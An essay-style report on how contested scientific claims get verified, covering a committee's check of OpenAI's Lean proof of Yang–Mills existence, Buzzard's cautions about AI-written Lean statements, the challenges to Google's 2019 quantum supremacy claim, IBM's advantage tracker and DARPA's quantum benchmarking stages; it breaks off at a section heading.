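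Mathematicians were pressing for the proof. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported on 5 November that the Lean version would come first and that 1,147 pages would come later. The committee kept to its timetable, announcing the release on Monday 9 November and putting the code on GitHub the next day. Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, noted that a part was still missing. Fifteen days had passed since OpenAI's announcement.

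By 25 November the committee had checked and reported on this first submission. In their fourth statement, which has the same title as the second, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) confirmed that it had passed their tests. They also released all the other OpenAI material they held, unaltered, with each item marked as unassessed. They listed the known problems and warned that the release was not an endorsement. The statement announced the release for the same day, so the committee broke its own rule of giving a day's warning, unless it had given notice elsewhere.

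### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

A computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but the hard question for Douglas and colleagues was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory the company had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed those too.

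This is a question of fit between test and claim, meaning whether someone has proved or measured what they announced. The fourth statement does not describe the weakness, but a cruder example shows how one can arise. A theory of particles that never interact satisfies the usual axioms for a quantum field theory, and mathematicians have long known how to construct one. A theorem stating only that there is a quantum theory that obeys the axioms would therefore be true but of little interest. Someone also has to show that the theory is Yang–Mills, for instance by showing that it behaves at very short distances as the standard calculations predict. OpenAI's first theorem evidently came much closer to meeting that requirement than this example does.

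4gravitons had expected this kind of trouble. In a field with so many competing assumptions, the blog argued, one person might believe they had already solved the problem while another found the solution completely unsatisfactory. Proving existence was therefore also a social problem, since people had to be convinced that a particular approach was adequate. A respected committee may help with that in a way a computer cannot.

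For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement in Lean's shared library, so there was hardly any doubt about what the code had to prove. The Yang–Mills committee had to write part of the criterion itself, and did so after it had seen the proof. A judge working in that order could shape the tests to suit the submission. That risk matters less for a formal proof than for most evidence, because other experts can read a formal test and decide whether it is strong enough.

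### Buzzard's questions about "checked in Lean"

Two days after the Yang–Mills code came out, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the blog Xena. The post sets out questions to ask about the code behind a claim that a theorem is right because Lean has checked it, particularly if an AI wrote that code. The first is whether the statement in Lean matches the statement in words.

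Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that appears to state this: for all *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* in ℕ, the natural numbers, if *n* ≥ 3 then *aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ*. The code compiles, but the statement is false because ℕ in Lean includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Buzzard's error is fairly safe, because Lean will reject any attempted proof of a false statement. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a careless repair required *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive and to add up to less than three. No such whole numbers exist, so the statement would be true only because it applied to nothing, and Lean would accept a very short proof. A newspaper could then accurately report that a computer had checked every step. The Yang–Mills theorem also had an error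 that made it easier to prove, though a far less serious one.

A person who knows Lean can spot either mistake in two lines. Other statements are much longer. Buzzard mentions a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines of new code because the shared library lacks the necessary definitions. The company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

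He thought the best evidence that Axiom had stated the theorem correctly was that its system had managed to prove it. The proof is good evidence that no definition accidentally left out one of the sporadic groups, since the classification would then be false and no proof could succeed. But if a definition accidentally let in too much, the theorem would be weaker and the proof might go through anyway, so a successful proof is poor evidence against that kind of error.

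Buzzard next checks whether the code compiles, which can require a lot of hardware. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he tried to compile its 13 million lines on his own machine, which ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and it lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in isolation from the rest of his machine, because AI-written code could in principle delete files. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a false proof. Using several checkers, as with the Riemann proof, helps guard against this.

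In OpenAI's release of 6 October, 290 theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, a lesser result though still an achievement. Xena also makes clear that OpenAI never claimed the code covered every paper's main theorem. It had only supplied code to go with each paper, apparently before some of the formalisations were complete.

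Outsiders noticed the general problem early. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results came with complete Lean certificates, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November Buzzard wrote that many of the papers had still not undergone all his tests, though he had no reason to expect failures. The tests require people who know both Lean and the paper's subject, and each paper needs different testers. Five eminent experts spent weeks on the Yang–Mills submission alone.

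### Larger claims in the same announcement

The committee's favourable verdict covers less than OpenAI announced. The announcement's heading was about quantum chromodynamics and completions of the Standard Model, but the first submission was about pure Yang–Mills theory.

| Claim | Position on 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pure Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions | Proved in Lean, and accepted after stronger tests |
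| The theory has a mass gap | Not part of OpenAI's claim, and still open |
| Quantum chromodynamics, with quarks, exists | Not covered by the committee's verdict |
| A unified completion of the Standard Model exists | Released unassessed, and disputed the same day |

The dispute over the last claim began within hours. On the evening of 25 November theHigherGeometer quoted a critic who had looked through the material and called it "simply fraudulent" for OpenAI to describe it as a "rigorous existence proof" of a unified completion of the Standard Model. The critic objected that the construction, which is based on the symmetry SU(5), has no Higgs field. SU(5) is large enough to contain the symmetries of all three forces in the Standard Model, but it is not apparent in the real world. A realistic theory therefore has to explain how it breaks into separate forces, and then how the Higgs field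 gives mass to the carriers of the weak force. According to the critic, the construction does neither.

If that is accurate, no proof checker could have detected the error, because the theorem doesn't match its English description. "Fraudulent" goes further than the evidence, since a missing field does not show that anyone meant to deceive. OpenAI had been more careful ten days earlier, when its *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice* presented other work, by the physicist Nathaniel Craig and GPT-6 Astra, as only a "candidate" definition.

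The committee also did not rule on what the AI had done by itself. 4gravitons noted that OpenAI had revealed little about how it got the result, apart from a rough timeline. A panel judging the system's capability would need to know how many attempts failed and how much people helped, though neither is needed to accept the theorem.

### Whether these were the right judges

OpenAI chose Gross, and Gross chose the other committee members. The two unions that rule on new elements draw panel members from both unions' nominees and exclude anyone who works for a claimant, but no comparable safeguard applied to OpenAI's choice of Gross. 4gravitons interpreted the approach to Gross as an attempt to win approval from someone theoretical physicists regard as a pillar of their field, and added that he is not known for this kind of mathematics.

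Some of the people he recruited have a direct connection to the topic. Jaffe, the Clay Institute's first president, has done major work on making quantum field theories mathematically consistent, and wrote the official description of the Yang–Mills problem with the physicist Edward Witten. Douglas has followed progress on the problem for twenty years. The blogger 4gravitons knew of no direct connection between the topic and Klebanov or Nekrasov.

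Prior ties to a problem are a much smaller worry than ties to the claimant. Someone who helped write the official description of the Yang–Mills problem is close to ideal for judging whether a formal statement captures the theory. Such ties are more awkward when the question is credit. Douglas and colleagues found that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited", but the fourth statement does not identify that work. If committee members wrote any of it, readers need to know. The finding seems to have had little effect on the outcome. The committee could deal with the weak theorem by writing better tests, but it still described the missing credit as a fault when it reported that the proof had passed.

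The members' ties to OpenAI are harder to assess. The statements of 3 and 25 November do not mention whether the company paid the members or covered their expenses. Craig, whom OpenAI describes as a visiting scientist, is a permanent member of the same institute as Gross, but he does not sit on the committee. The best evidence of the committee's independence is that it publicly said OpenAI had offered an inadequate theorem and had failed to credit others properly. A committee that wanted only to please OpenAI could have kept quiet about both.

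The committee also had to consider OpenAI's rivals. Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician involved in the Navier–Stokes dispute, had been working on the same problem and had posted unfinished work. According to OpenAI's timeline, its own result came first. While OpenAI's proof was secret, neither Sussman and Alpöge nor other outsiders could compare it with the unfinished work. The committee offered to examine other work on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory and received several submissions, though it could not promise to review them all. People who submitted work could still publish it whenever they liked.

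### The argument over secrecy

Peter Woit, who writes the physics blog Not Even Wrong, gave his posts on the affair titles such as "Secret Unified Physics Slop" and "The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt". The committee conceded that there were good arguments on both sides, but replied that it wanted a policy it could apply to anyone. It said OpenAI had brought it an important claim that it had neither expected nor asked for, so it thought it right to check before distributing.

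The weak theorem and the missing credits strengthened this view and persuaded the committee that a group in its position should hold material for "a short, fixed period" and then release it with an account of what it does and does not establish. It cited the precedent of arXiv, a preprint server that holds papers for a few days while moderators look at them.

The comparison leaves out OpenAI's announcement. An author whose paper is waiting at arXiv has usually not told the press about it. OpenAI announced its result on 26 October, fifteen days before the public could read the proof. A hold of the same length would have done much less harm if the company had said nothing until it ended. As far as its statements show, the committee had no control over the announcement date, but it could have made OpenAI's silence during the hold a condition of taking part.

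It is also not clear that secrecy helped the committee find the flaws. Outsiders could have examined the theorem at the same time, and the objection about the Higgs field shows how quickly an interested reader can find a possible mismatch. Secrecy did not prevent the main drawback of openness either, since thousands of people read OpenAI's description before anyone qualified had compared it with the theorem.

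The committee's most useful conclusion was that a group that applies a policy of delaying results should not also set that policy. It said the physics community should decide the policy in an open discussion, preferably held by a professional society. Because that discussion had not taken place, the committee published everything on 25 November, and it will not delay releases until the discussion happens. By then it had followed its own policy for a month. It could have released everything immediately from the first day, with each item marked unassessed, and done the same checking without having to defend the secrecy.

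## The 2019 quantum supremacy claim and its challengers

The Yang–Mills committee checked OpenAI's proof before outsiders could see it. Google, by contrast, put its quantum computer's outputs online when it announced in October 2019 that it had achieved quantum supremacy. Anyone could challenge the claim, and nobody appointed a panel to judge it. IBM, which also builds quantum computers, published a rebuttal two days before Google's paper appeared, and the argument lasted about five years.

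A claim of quantum supremacy is a comparison with ordinary ("classical") computers, so better classical methods can make it untrue even if the quantum computer stays the same. Definitions of quantum supremacy also differ. The review *Superconducting Quantum Computing* (2020) requires a problem that classical computers "practically cannot" solve, while *Superconducting Qubits* (2019), another review, requires only that the quantum computer be significantly faster than the best-known classical algorithm.

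Google's claim combined a measurement of its own chip with a forecast about other people's machines. In *Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor*, Arute, Brandão and colleagues (2019) reported that the chip, Sycamore, took about 200 seconds to do a certain task, and estimated that a state-of-the-art supercomputer would need about 10,000 years.

### Sampling from a random circuit

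An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a combination of the two. A full description of *n* qubits generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes. Sycamore used 53 qubits, so it had about 9 × 10¹⁵ amplitudes. A measurement gives a single string of 53 zeros and ones, not the amplitudes themselves. Each amplitude determines only how likely its string is to appear.

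A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations, called gates, on qubits. In random circuit sampling, experimenters choose many of the gates at random, then run the circuit repeatedly and record the string of bits it outputs each time. Amplitudes reinforce or cancel each other during a run, making some strings more likely than others, in a pattern that physicists compare to the speckles in laser light. The task is to produce strings with roughly these probabilities. Sycamore's hardest circuits had 20 cycles, with 1,113 gates on single qubits and 430 on pairs.

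The strings are useless. Hagar points out in *Seven Years Ago Google's Quantum Computer Solved a Useless Problem* that this was intentional, since supremacy required only a real computation that classical machines could not manage. Google had also set the challenge itself. Its researchers described the plan in *A blueprint for demonstrating quantum supremacy with superconducting qubits* (2017) and tried it on nine qubits.

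For the full experiment, Google's team switched to a two-qubit gate with no known advantage in applications. With some classical methods, each such gate multiplies the simulation time by four, compared with two for the old gate. In *Quantum supremacy* (2019), Aaronson, a computer scientist and one of the referees of Google's paper, thought this was within the rules. But it means that the claimant chose both the task and the features of the machine that made the task hard for everyone else.

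### The cross-entropy score

Even a few million outputs will almost never include the same string twice, because there are so many possible strings. Experimenters therefore cannot measure the frequencies and compare them with theory. Google instead used a classical computer to calculate how probable each observed string should have been, and combined the results in a cross-entropy score:

*F* = 2ⁿ × (average ideal probability of the observed outputs) − 1

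Guessing strings uniformly at random gives an average ideal probability of 1/2ⁿ and a score of 0. In a large random circuit, the ideal probabilities follow an exponential distribution, in which most strings are less likely than average and a few are several times more likely. A perfect device draws the likely strings more often, and Google's *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019) shows that the average ideal probability of its outputs is about 2/2ⁿ, which gives a score of about 1. A noisy device that works perfectly in a fraction *F* of its runs, and gives random strings otherwise, scores *F*.

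Sycamore scored 0.00224. On this model, about one output in 450 came from a run without errors and the rest were noise. The hardware should have produced roughly this result, since a run with about 1,600 gates and readouts and an average error rate of 0.4% has about a 0.2% chance of finishing without an error.

Google needed many outputs to distinguish such a small score from zero. The statistical error is about 1/√*N* for *N* outputs, so a million outputs give an error of 0.001, nearly half the score. Google took three million outputs from each of ten circuits, which reduced the statistical error to 0.00018. Allowing for drift in the chip's performance raised the total error to 0.00021.

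Google then tested whether the true score could be 0.001 or less, a stricter hypothesis than a score of zero. It chose 0.001 because it had estimated that a classical machine with a million processor cores would need 5,000 years to reach that score. The measured score was about six standard errors above 0.001. Classical computing time rises in proportion to the score, so a score of 0.002 corresponds to the widely quoted 10,000 years. More sampling could have made the measured score more precise, but it could not have revealed a mistake in the estimate of classical computing time.

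### Checking circuits that nobody could simulate

Calculating an output's ideal probability requires simulating the circuit on a classical computer. Google said this would take 10,000 years for the hardest circuits, so the score of 0.00224 came from slightly easier versions of those circuits.

Google made these simplified circuits by dividing the chip into two halves. In "patch" circuits it removed every gate connecting the halves, scored each half separately and multiplied the results. In "elided" circuits it removed only some of the earliest connecting gates, so that the halves still interacted but a large computing cluster could calculate the probabilities. On smaller circuits, where Google could also score the complete version, the elided score averaged 1.01 times the full score, with a spread of 5%. Patch scores usually agreed with the full scores to within about 5%. Google also predicted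 the patch scores by multiplying the reliabilities of all the individual gates and readouts, and the predictions came within 10 to 20% of the measured scores.

The 53-qubit score comes from elided circuits, and Google assumed that the complete circuits would score equally well. That assumption could have been wrong if some kind of error appeared only when the two halves of the circuit were fully entangled, meaning linked so that neither has a complete description of its own. Google argued in its supplement that the 53-qubit elided circuits kept enough gates between the halves to produce nearly as much entanglement as the complete ones.

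Aaronson found the assumption plausible, but his biggest complaint as a referee was the lack of direct verification. Google responded by adding a paragraph about the largest case it had checked directly, which used all 53 qubits with a simpler arrangement of gates. A million cores could sample that circuit in 130 seconds, so this test was not evidence of supremacy over a large supercomputer.

Google had also saved the outputs of the hardest circuits in case someone could check them later. In 2022 Yong Liu and colleagues did so on a Chinese Sunway supercomputer, spending eight and a half days calculating the exact probabilities of three million saved outputs. They got a score of 0.00191, with a statistical error of about 0.0006 for that many outputs, so Google's extrapolation had been right. Progress in classical computing had made it possible to confirm this first half of Google's claim,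 though it also undermined the second half.

### From 10,000 years to less than the chip's own time

Google's estimate relied on a method that simulates the two halves of the chip separately and then joins them. Each of the 35 gates across the dividing line splits into four terms, so an exact simulation has to add up 4³⁵ combinations of terms, or about 10²¹. Adding up only 0.2% of them produces outputs with a score of about 0.002, so the computing time is proportional to the score.

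The 10,000-year figure was an extrapolation. With another program, Google had sampled circuits of 12 cycles in 1.29 hours on Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer. At 14 cycles, it ran a tiny part of the calculation and estimated that the rest would take 68 days. From 16 cycles, the program needed too much memory to be practical. The supplement also describes a way of merging gates that would make simulating the hardest circuits 16 times faster, which alone would have reduced the 10,000 years to about 600. It notes that the published timings do not include this improvement.

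IBM found a way to save much more time. *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits* (2019) proposed storing all the amplitudes on Summit's hard disks and updating them gate by gate. At eight bytes each, 2⁵³ amplitudes take up 72 petabytes, and Summit had 250 petabytes of disk. In *On "quantum supremacy"*, IBM estimated that the simulation would take 2.5 days. The result would also be far more accurate than Sycamore's, because Summit would calculate every amplitude.

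IBM never ran this simulation. Google stood by its estimate of 10,000 years, according to Quanta Magazine (2019), but several outside experts thought IBM was probably right. Aaronson saw little reason to doubt IBM's analysis and did not know why Google had overlooked disk storage. He added that 55 qubits would have exceeded the disks' capacity, since each added qubit doubles the storage needed. Physics World's *Is Google's quantum supremacy not so supreme after all* reported that, on IBM's estimate, Sycamore was still about 1,000 times faster than Summit, rather than more than a billion times faster.

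The completed runs came later and used a different approach, the tensor network, which represents a circuit as many small, linked arrays of numbers. A computer multiplies and sums these arrays in an order that keeps the intermediate results manageable. In March 2021, Feng Pan and Pan Zhang reported in *Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits* that they had used this approach on 60 graphics processors to produce a million outputs with a score of 0.739, more than 300 times Google's. But they had fixed some of the digits in advance, so the outputs resembled one another in a way that Sycamore's did not.

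Eight months later, Pan, Chen and Zhang (2021) removed this shortcut. In *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits*, they generated a million independent outputs on 512 GPUs in about 15 hours. They accepted a rough approximation to the circuit's state, with a fidelity of about 0.0037, since Sycamore's own outputs were mostly noise. They estimated that one of the largest supercomputers could do the same in a few dozen seconds. In 2024, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Leapfrogging Sycamore* that they had used 1,432 GPUs to generate independent outputs that scored higher than Sycamore's, seven times faster than the chip.

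| Source | Hardware | Time | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | Supercomputer equal to a million cores | 10,000 years | 0.002 | Estimate |
| IBM, 2019 | Summit and its disks | 2.5 days | Close to 1 | Estimate |
| Pan and Zhang, March 2021 | 60 GPUs | 5 days | 0.739 | Completed, with correlated outputs |
| Pan and colleagues, November 2021 | 512 GPUs | 15 hours | About 0.0037 | Completed |
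| Pan and colleagues, November 2021 | One of the largest supercomputers | A few dozen seconds | About 0.0037 | Estimate |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 1,432 GPUs | A seventh of Sycamore's | Above Sycamore's | Completed |

Google's researchers later lowered their own figure. In a 2023 preprint about a larger chip, they estimated that Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, could match the 2019 experiment in about six seconds.

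### Passing the test without doing the task

The March 2021 run scored higher than Google's processor but did not perform the same task. The score measures how likely the outputs are, so someone who can calculate probabilities can raise it by picking likely strings. If a simulator calculates the probabilities of two million strings and discards the less likely half, the exponential distribution implies that the remaining million will score about 0.69. If someone could find the single most likely string and print it a million times, the result would score about 36, although a perfect quantum computer scores 1.

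This was a reason to doubt classical rivals that reported only a score, but not Sycamore, which had no way of calculating probabilities and selecting its outputs. How well the test supported a claim therefore depended on whether it was applied to a quantum processor or a classical simulation. No arbiter existed to set a separate rule for simulations, so the challengers adopted one themselves. Pan and colleagues wrote that a simulation should also produce uncorrelated samples, and they acknowledged that with the older methods this would have meant repeating the calculation thousands of times.

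In 2019, Aaronson and his student Sam Gunn gave theoretical support for the score. They showed that a fast way to fake it would also yield a fast way to estimate the output probabilities of random circuits slightly better than by always guessing 1/2ⁿ. They believed that estimating them this well was hard, though nobody had proved it. Aaronson conceded that someone might still find a trick, but expected that adding 10, 20 or 30 qubits would defeat it.

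In 2021 Xun Gao and colleagues at Harvard and elsewhere simulated quantum circuits by cutting them into small pieces, simulating each piece separately and ignoring most of the connections between them. In two seconds on one GPU, this method achieved between 2 and 12% of the scores that quantum experiments had reported. This was too little to pass Google's test, but the method's scores fell more slowly than those of noisy chips as the circuits grew. Adding qubits would therefore favor the classical method over the quantum chips unless the chips also became less noisy.

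In 2022, Dorit Aharonov and colleagues proved that if every gate has a fixed error rate, a classical algorithm can imitate the outputs of noisy random circuits in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of qubits. The proof assumes a technical condition that random circuits satisfy once they are deep enough. They acknowledged that the algorithm was far too slow to use on a real experiment. But the result means that random circuit sampling cannot stay ahead of classical computers indefinitely through larger chips alone, without better gates or error correction.

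### What peer review checked

*Nature* received Google's paper on 22 July 2019, accepted it on 20 September and published it on 23 October. The referees could examine the statistics and the reasoning behind the extrapolated score. At least one of them, Aaronson, did so carefully, and asked for a directly verified case. He knew Google's simulation method well, because he and Lijie Chen had devised the algorithm behind it, but he did not anticipate IBM's use of the disks.

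Refereeing has a fairly natural limit with claims like quantum supremacy. A referee can check that a particular classical algorithm would take 10,000 years, but the 2019 claim was that nobody had found, or could find, a much faster one. Testing that requires many people to look for a faster algorithm, preferably people who want to find one.

The challengers got an early start only because a draft of the paper leaked through NASA in September, about five weeks before publication, as Gibney (2019) reported in *Google Quantum Supremacy*. IBM had its rebuttal ready before the paper came out. The leak created an unplanned challenge period, but it came too late to help the referees because *Nature* accepted the paper at about the same time. The journal's embargo rules also stopped Google from answering critics in public until publication day. If Google had released the draft in July, the 10,000-year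 estimate might never have been published.

Another critic, the mathematician Gil Kalai, attacked the first half of the claim. He had predicted for years that quantum supremacy was impossible, and argued that Google must have done the experiment wrongly and would have to retract the result. Aaronson replied that one of the checks Kalai wanted was already in a 2018 paper. Kalai had also suspected that Google needed to recalibrate the chip for each circuit. Aaronson's response to this relied on a private assurance from John Martinis, who led the experiment.

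The best answer to such doubts came in 2021, when Chinese researchers reported in *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* that their chip, Zuchongzhi, had sampled random circuits with 56 qubits and 20 cycles. They estimated that these circuits were 100 to 1,000 times harder to simulate than Sycamore's. Because another laboratory had done the same kind of experiment on its own chip, an undetected mistake at Google became much less likely.

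### Whether the claim was false

According to Science News' *Google claimed quantum supremacy in 2019*, people disagreed at the end of 2019 about whether the result counted as supremacy. They still disagree to some extent, but the separate parts of the claim are now easier to judge.

Sycamore did what Google reported, and the extrapolated score was sound. The estimate of 10,000 years for a classical simulation was wrong when it was published, because Summit and the disks needed for a faster simulation already existed. Most people would have read the figure as the time a supercomputer needed, although one could defend it as the time needed with the methods Google knew about.

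On the looser definition, a large lead over the best-known classical algorithm, Google's claim was true in 2019 and for a while afterward. Sycamore would still have been 1,000 times faster than the classical simulation IBM proposed. No classical computer is known to have completed the task under Google's conditions in less time than the chip before 2024, although the estimate by Pan and colleagues suggests that a large supercomputer might have done so in 2021. On the stricter definition, a task that classical computers practically cannot do, the claim was probably premature. IBM's simulation would have occupied the world's fastest computer for two and a half days, which is a long time, but laboratories do spend that long on calculations they care about.

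Aaronson had expected something like this. He compared supremacy to eradicating measles, which people could achieve, "temporarily" undo and achieve again, unlike the moon landing. His standard, which differed from the two above, was whether the classical computing resources required grew exponentially with the size of the chip. He therefore thought IBM's rebuttal did not undo Google's achievement. He had been much more critical of earlier claims by the Canadian company D-Wave, because he never saw a convincing case that its advantage would grow as it upgraded its machines. By his standard, the 2022 theorem is a more serious problem for Sycamore than any of the faster simulations.

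Nearly all the serious challengers had a competing interest. Zhao and colleagues called their run the "first unambiguous experimental evidence to refute" Google's claim. Some of them belonged to the Chinese group behind the Zuchongzhi quantum processor, which had described its own advantage as "unambiguous" three years earlier. These interests mattered less than they would on a panel, because an outsider who distrusts IBM can still check its arithmetic, and Pan and colleagues released the outputs of their simulation. But no arbiter was responsible for announcing the results of these challenges, so a newspaper reader had no obvious place to learn that Google's 10,000-year estimate no longer held.

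### Larger machines and more useful claims

Google predicted in its 2019 paper that simulations would need less computation over time but that better quantum hardware would stay ahead of them. In a 2023 preprint, it reported sampling with 70 qubits and estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need 47 years to do the same. In December 2024, Google announced that a newer chip, Willow, had completed in under five minutes a sampling task that would take a top supercomputer 10²⁵ years. Such figures may hold up longer than the first one did because Willow has more qubits and lower error rates, but they are still estimates of how long the best known classical methods would take.

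D-Wave renewed its own claim in March 2025. Its machines are quantum annealers, which change the interactions between qubits gradually instead of applying a sequence of gates. The company reported in *Science* that one of them had taken minutes to simulate spin glasses, a kind of magnet with conflicting internal forces, and that a supercomputer would need nearly a million years. Groups at the Flatiron Institute in New York and at EPFL in Switzerland soon published classical simulations of some of the same problems. D-Wave answered that these simulations had not covered all the shapes, sizes and measurements in its paper.

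That defence is legitimate, but it narrows the claim. A rival who matches the easier cases refutes any general claim about spin glasses but leaves the hardest cases open. Hernández (2026), in *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks*, has since reported that a classical computation was more accurate than a quantum annealer for some spin glasses. This is a stronger result than showing that a classical computation is fast enough, because it casts doubt on the annealer's answer as well as its advantage over classical computers.

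Google tried to make its results verifiable in an experiment on its Willow chip, announced in October 2025. The chip runs a circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit and runs the circuit backwards, which shows how the disturbance has spread. The result is an average value instead of a random string, so a second quantum computer should get the same number. Brevix's *Quantum Computing Briefing* (2026) reports that the experiment took about two hours and would take a classical machine an estimated three years, about 13,000 times as long. Researchers had spent about ten person-years looking for faster classical methods before Google made the claim.

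Google had evidently learned from 2019, when IBM found the faster method within weeks. The ten person-years that Google's side spent attacking the new claim are valuable, though less so than the same effort by competitors, and Brevix describes the result as credible but from a single team. Most of the verification also has to wait until another laboratory has a machine good enough to repeat the whole experiment.

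### The tracker and open challenge as a procedure

In November 2025, IBM, the Flatiron Institute, Algorithmiq and BlueQubit launched the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public list of quantum advantage claims. The tracker sets up a formal procedure for the kind of challenge Google's claim faced. A claimant posts a circuit, a result and the computing time, and anyone may post a classical calculation that does as well or better. IBM expects that either the community will disprove a claim or the advantage will hold.

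The Quantum Advantage Tracker has 30 submissions, according to IBM, and people from organisations such as Caltech and Los Alamos National Laboratory both submit and review entries. Its *Benchmarking quantum advantage* uses the label "active candidate" only for results that classical methods have not yet reliably matched. PostQuantum, an industry analysis site, stresses that these candidates are awaiting further tests and that nobody has ruled in their favour.

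One entry, for a circuit with 49 qubits and 1,296 gates that an IBM machine ran in 4,120 seconds, shows how much the label leaves open. Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers* says that validation in this category requires mathematically proven error bounds, but it lists this entry's value as 0.649 and its bounds as "N/A". PostQuantum explains that the method used to correct for noise is a heuristic, with no known limit on how wrong its answer may be. Five variants of the experiment agreed to within 0.03, which is good evidence of stability but would not reveal an error common to all of them.

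On 30 July 2026 IBM claimed quantum advantage on the basis of three papers. The newsletter Quantum Pirates, in *IBM Quantum advantage, Claude cracks HAWK PQC*, describes them in detail:

- IBM and the University of Chicago sampled a 70-qubit circuit in about 15 minutes. They discarded runs in which extra qubits had detected an error, and certified a fidelity of at least 0.284 with 95% confidence, more than 100 times Sycamore's.
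- The company Qedma and its partners simulated a magnet under a repeating external force, with up to 74 qubits. The classical methods gave unstable or conflicting answers, and machines from another maker, Quantinuum, reproduced part of the result.
- Algorithmiq simulated an uneven material and argued that one can trust such a result by testing the process on smaller cases and under altered noise, even if no classical computer can check the answer.

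The first paper addresses Sycamore's main weakness, because the certificate applies to the hard circuit itself. The second is more interesting scientifically but harder to judge. If three classical methods disagree, at least two are wrong, but the quantum answer may be wrong too. IBM has reason to be careful, because in 2023 it announced results from a 127-qubit chip that were beyond brute-force simulation, and other researchers reproduced them on a laptop within weeks.

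Algorithmiq's co-founder Matteo Rossi told StorageReview that the simulation was "open to anyone who wants to try to disprove it classically" and had withstood eight months of challenge. The company also released its best classical software for others to use, which makes a challenge easier. But eight months offers only limited reassurance. Completed simulations of Sycamore took about a year and a half to appear, even though it was the most famous result in the field. An obscure entry might survive because nobody has tried very hard to refute it, and the list of successful challenges doesn't show outsiders how many people tried and failed.

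The tracker also sets no date by which a candidate becomes an accepted result. On the day the three papers came out, IBM's director of research, Jay Gambetta, said the world was "now firmly in the quantum advantage era". IBM had earlier predicted that the community would find the first advantages by the end of 2026. IBM helped to launch the list, contributes entries and reviews, and sells the machines, so its announcement cannot be treated as a verdict. A public list is also of little use to companies that keep their designs secret, some of which have submitted to confidential government testing instead.

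## Judging technology that its makers keep secret

A company that publishes enough for outsiders to check a new chip may also show competitors how to build it. The working parties on new elements relied on published papers, and anyone could download the outputs behind Google's Sycamore claim. Neither approach works when the decisive evidence is a trade secret. An arbiter can still examine it under a promise of confidentiality, but everyone else has to decide how far to trust a verdict without seeing the reasons. The Yang–Mills committee asked people to do that for about a month, but with a commercial design they may have to do it for decades.

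The main programme of this kind is the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which DARPA, the US defence research agency, started in July 2024 to find out whether anyone can build a "utility-scale" quantum computer by 2033. DARPA defines this as a machine whose "computational value exceeds its cost".

A useless calculation like Sycamore's could not meet this criterion, however fast it ran. But applying the criterion requires estimating what the machine's answers are worth, which depends partly on what ordinary computers can do. DARPA's call for new entrants, *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), acknowledges that for most proposed applications nobody has completed a rigorous comparison with the best classical alternatives. A better classical algorithm could therefore overturn a judgment that a machine had met the criterion, as it could with a claim of quantum supremacy. The short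 definition also does not specify whether the cost includes years of development.

### What companies have to show

A company first sends an abstract. If DARPA invites it to continue, it submits a full proposal and gives a one-hour presentation, followed by two hours of questions. The companies DARPA accepts then go through up to three stages.

| Stage | What the company must show | Usual length | Most DARPA will pay | Companies listed on 8 October 2026 |
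|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A plausible concept for a complete machine | 6 months | $1 million | 2 |
| B | A plan for building it, with the risks and the prototypes that would reduce them | 12 months | $15 million | 7 |
| C | That the machine can be built as designed and will work as intended | About 36 months | $300 million | 6 |

In Stage A the company hands over a draft report on its design, and the inspectors review it in person in the fourth month. They assess whether the company has supplied enough data on each component and whether the component's design is as good as one can expect so early. Before the company delivers its final report, the inspectors present their understanding of the architecture, which lets the company correct a misreading before it affects the outcome.

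Stage C is the first stage in which inspectors mainly test hardware. Data Center Dynamics' *DARPA announces 15 companies selected for first phase* reports that Joe Altepeter, who ran the programme in its first years, promised that a full-size team would examine "the components, subsystems, and algorithms" without slowing the companies down. Even so, a company that entered in October 2026 and took the usual 36 months would finish in late 2029. It could pass without having built a useful quantum computer, because the test is whether the design will work.

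DARPA pays companies as they reach agreed milestones. In Stage C, its payments in any year cannot exceed half of what the company spends on developing the machine, so a company cannot rely on the programme for all its development funding. Unusually for an inspector, DARPA pays the companies it inspects, so it lacks the reason to please them that an auditor has when the client pays the bill. It might still be slow to give up on a design after spending $200 million on it.

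### Who inspects, and who sees the results

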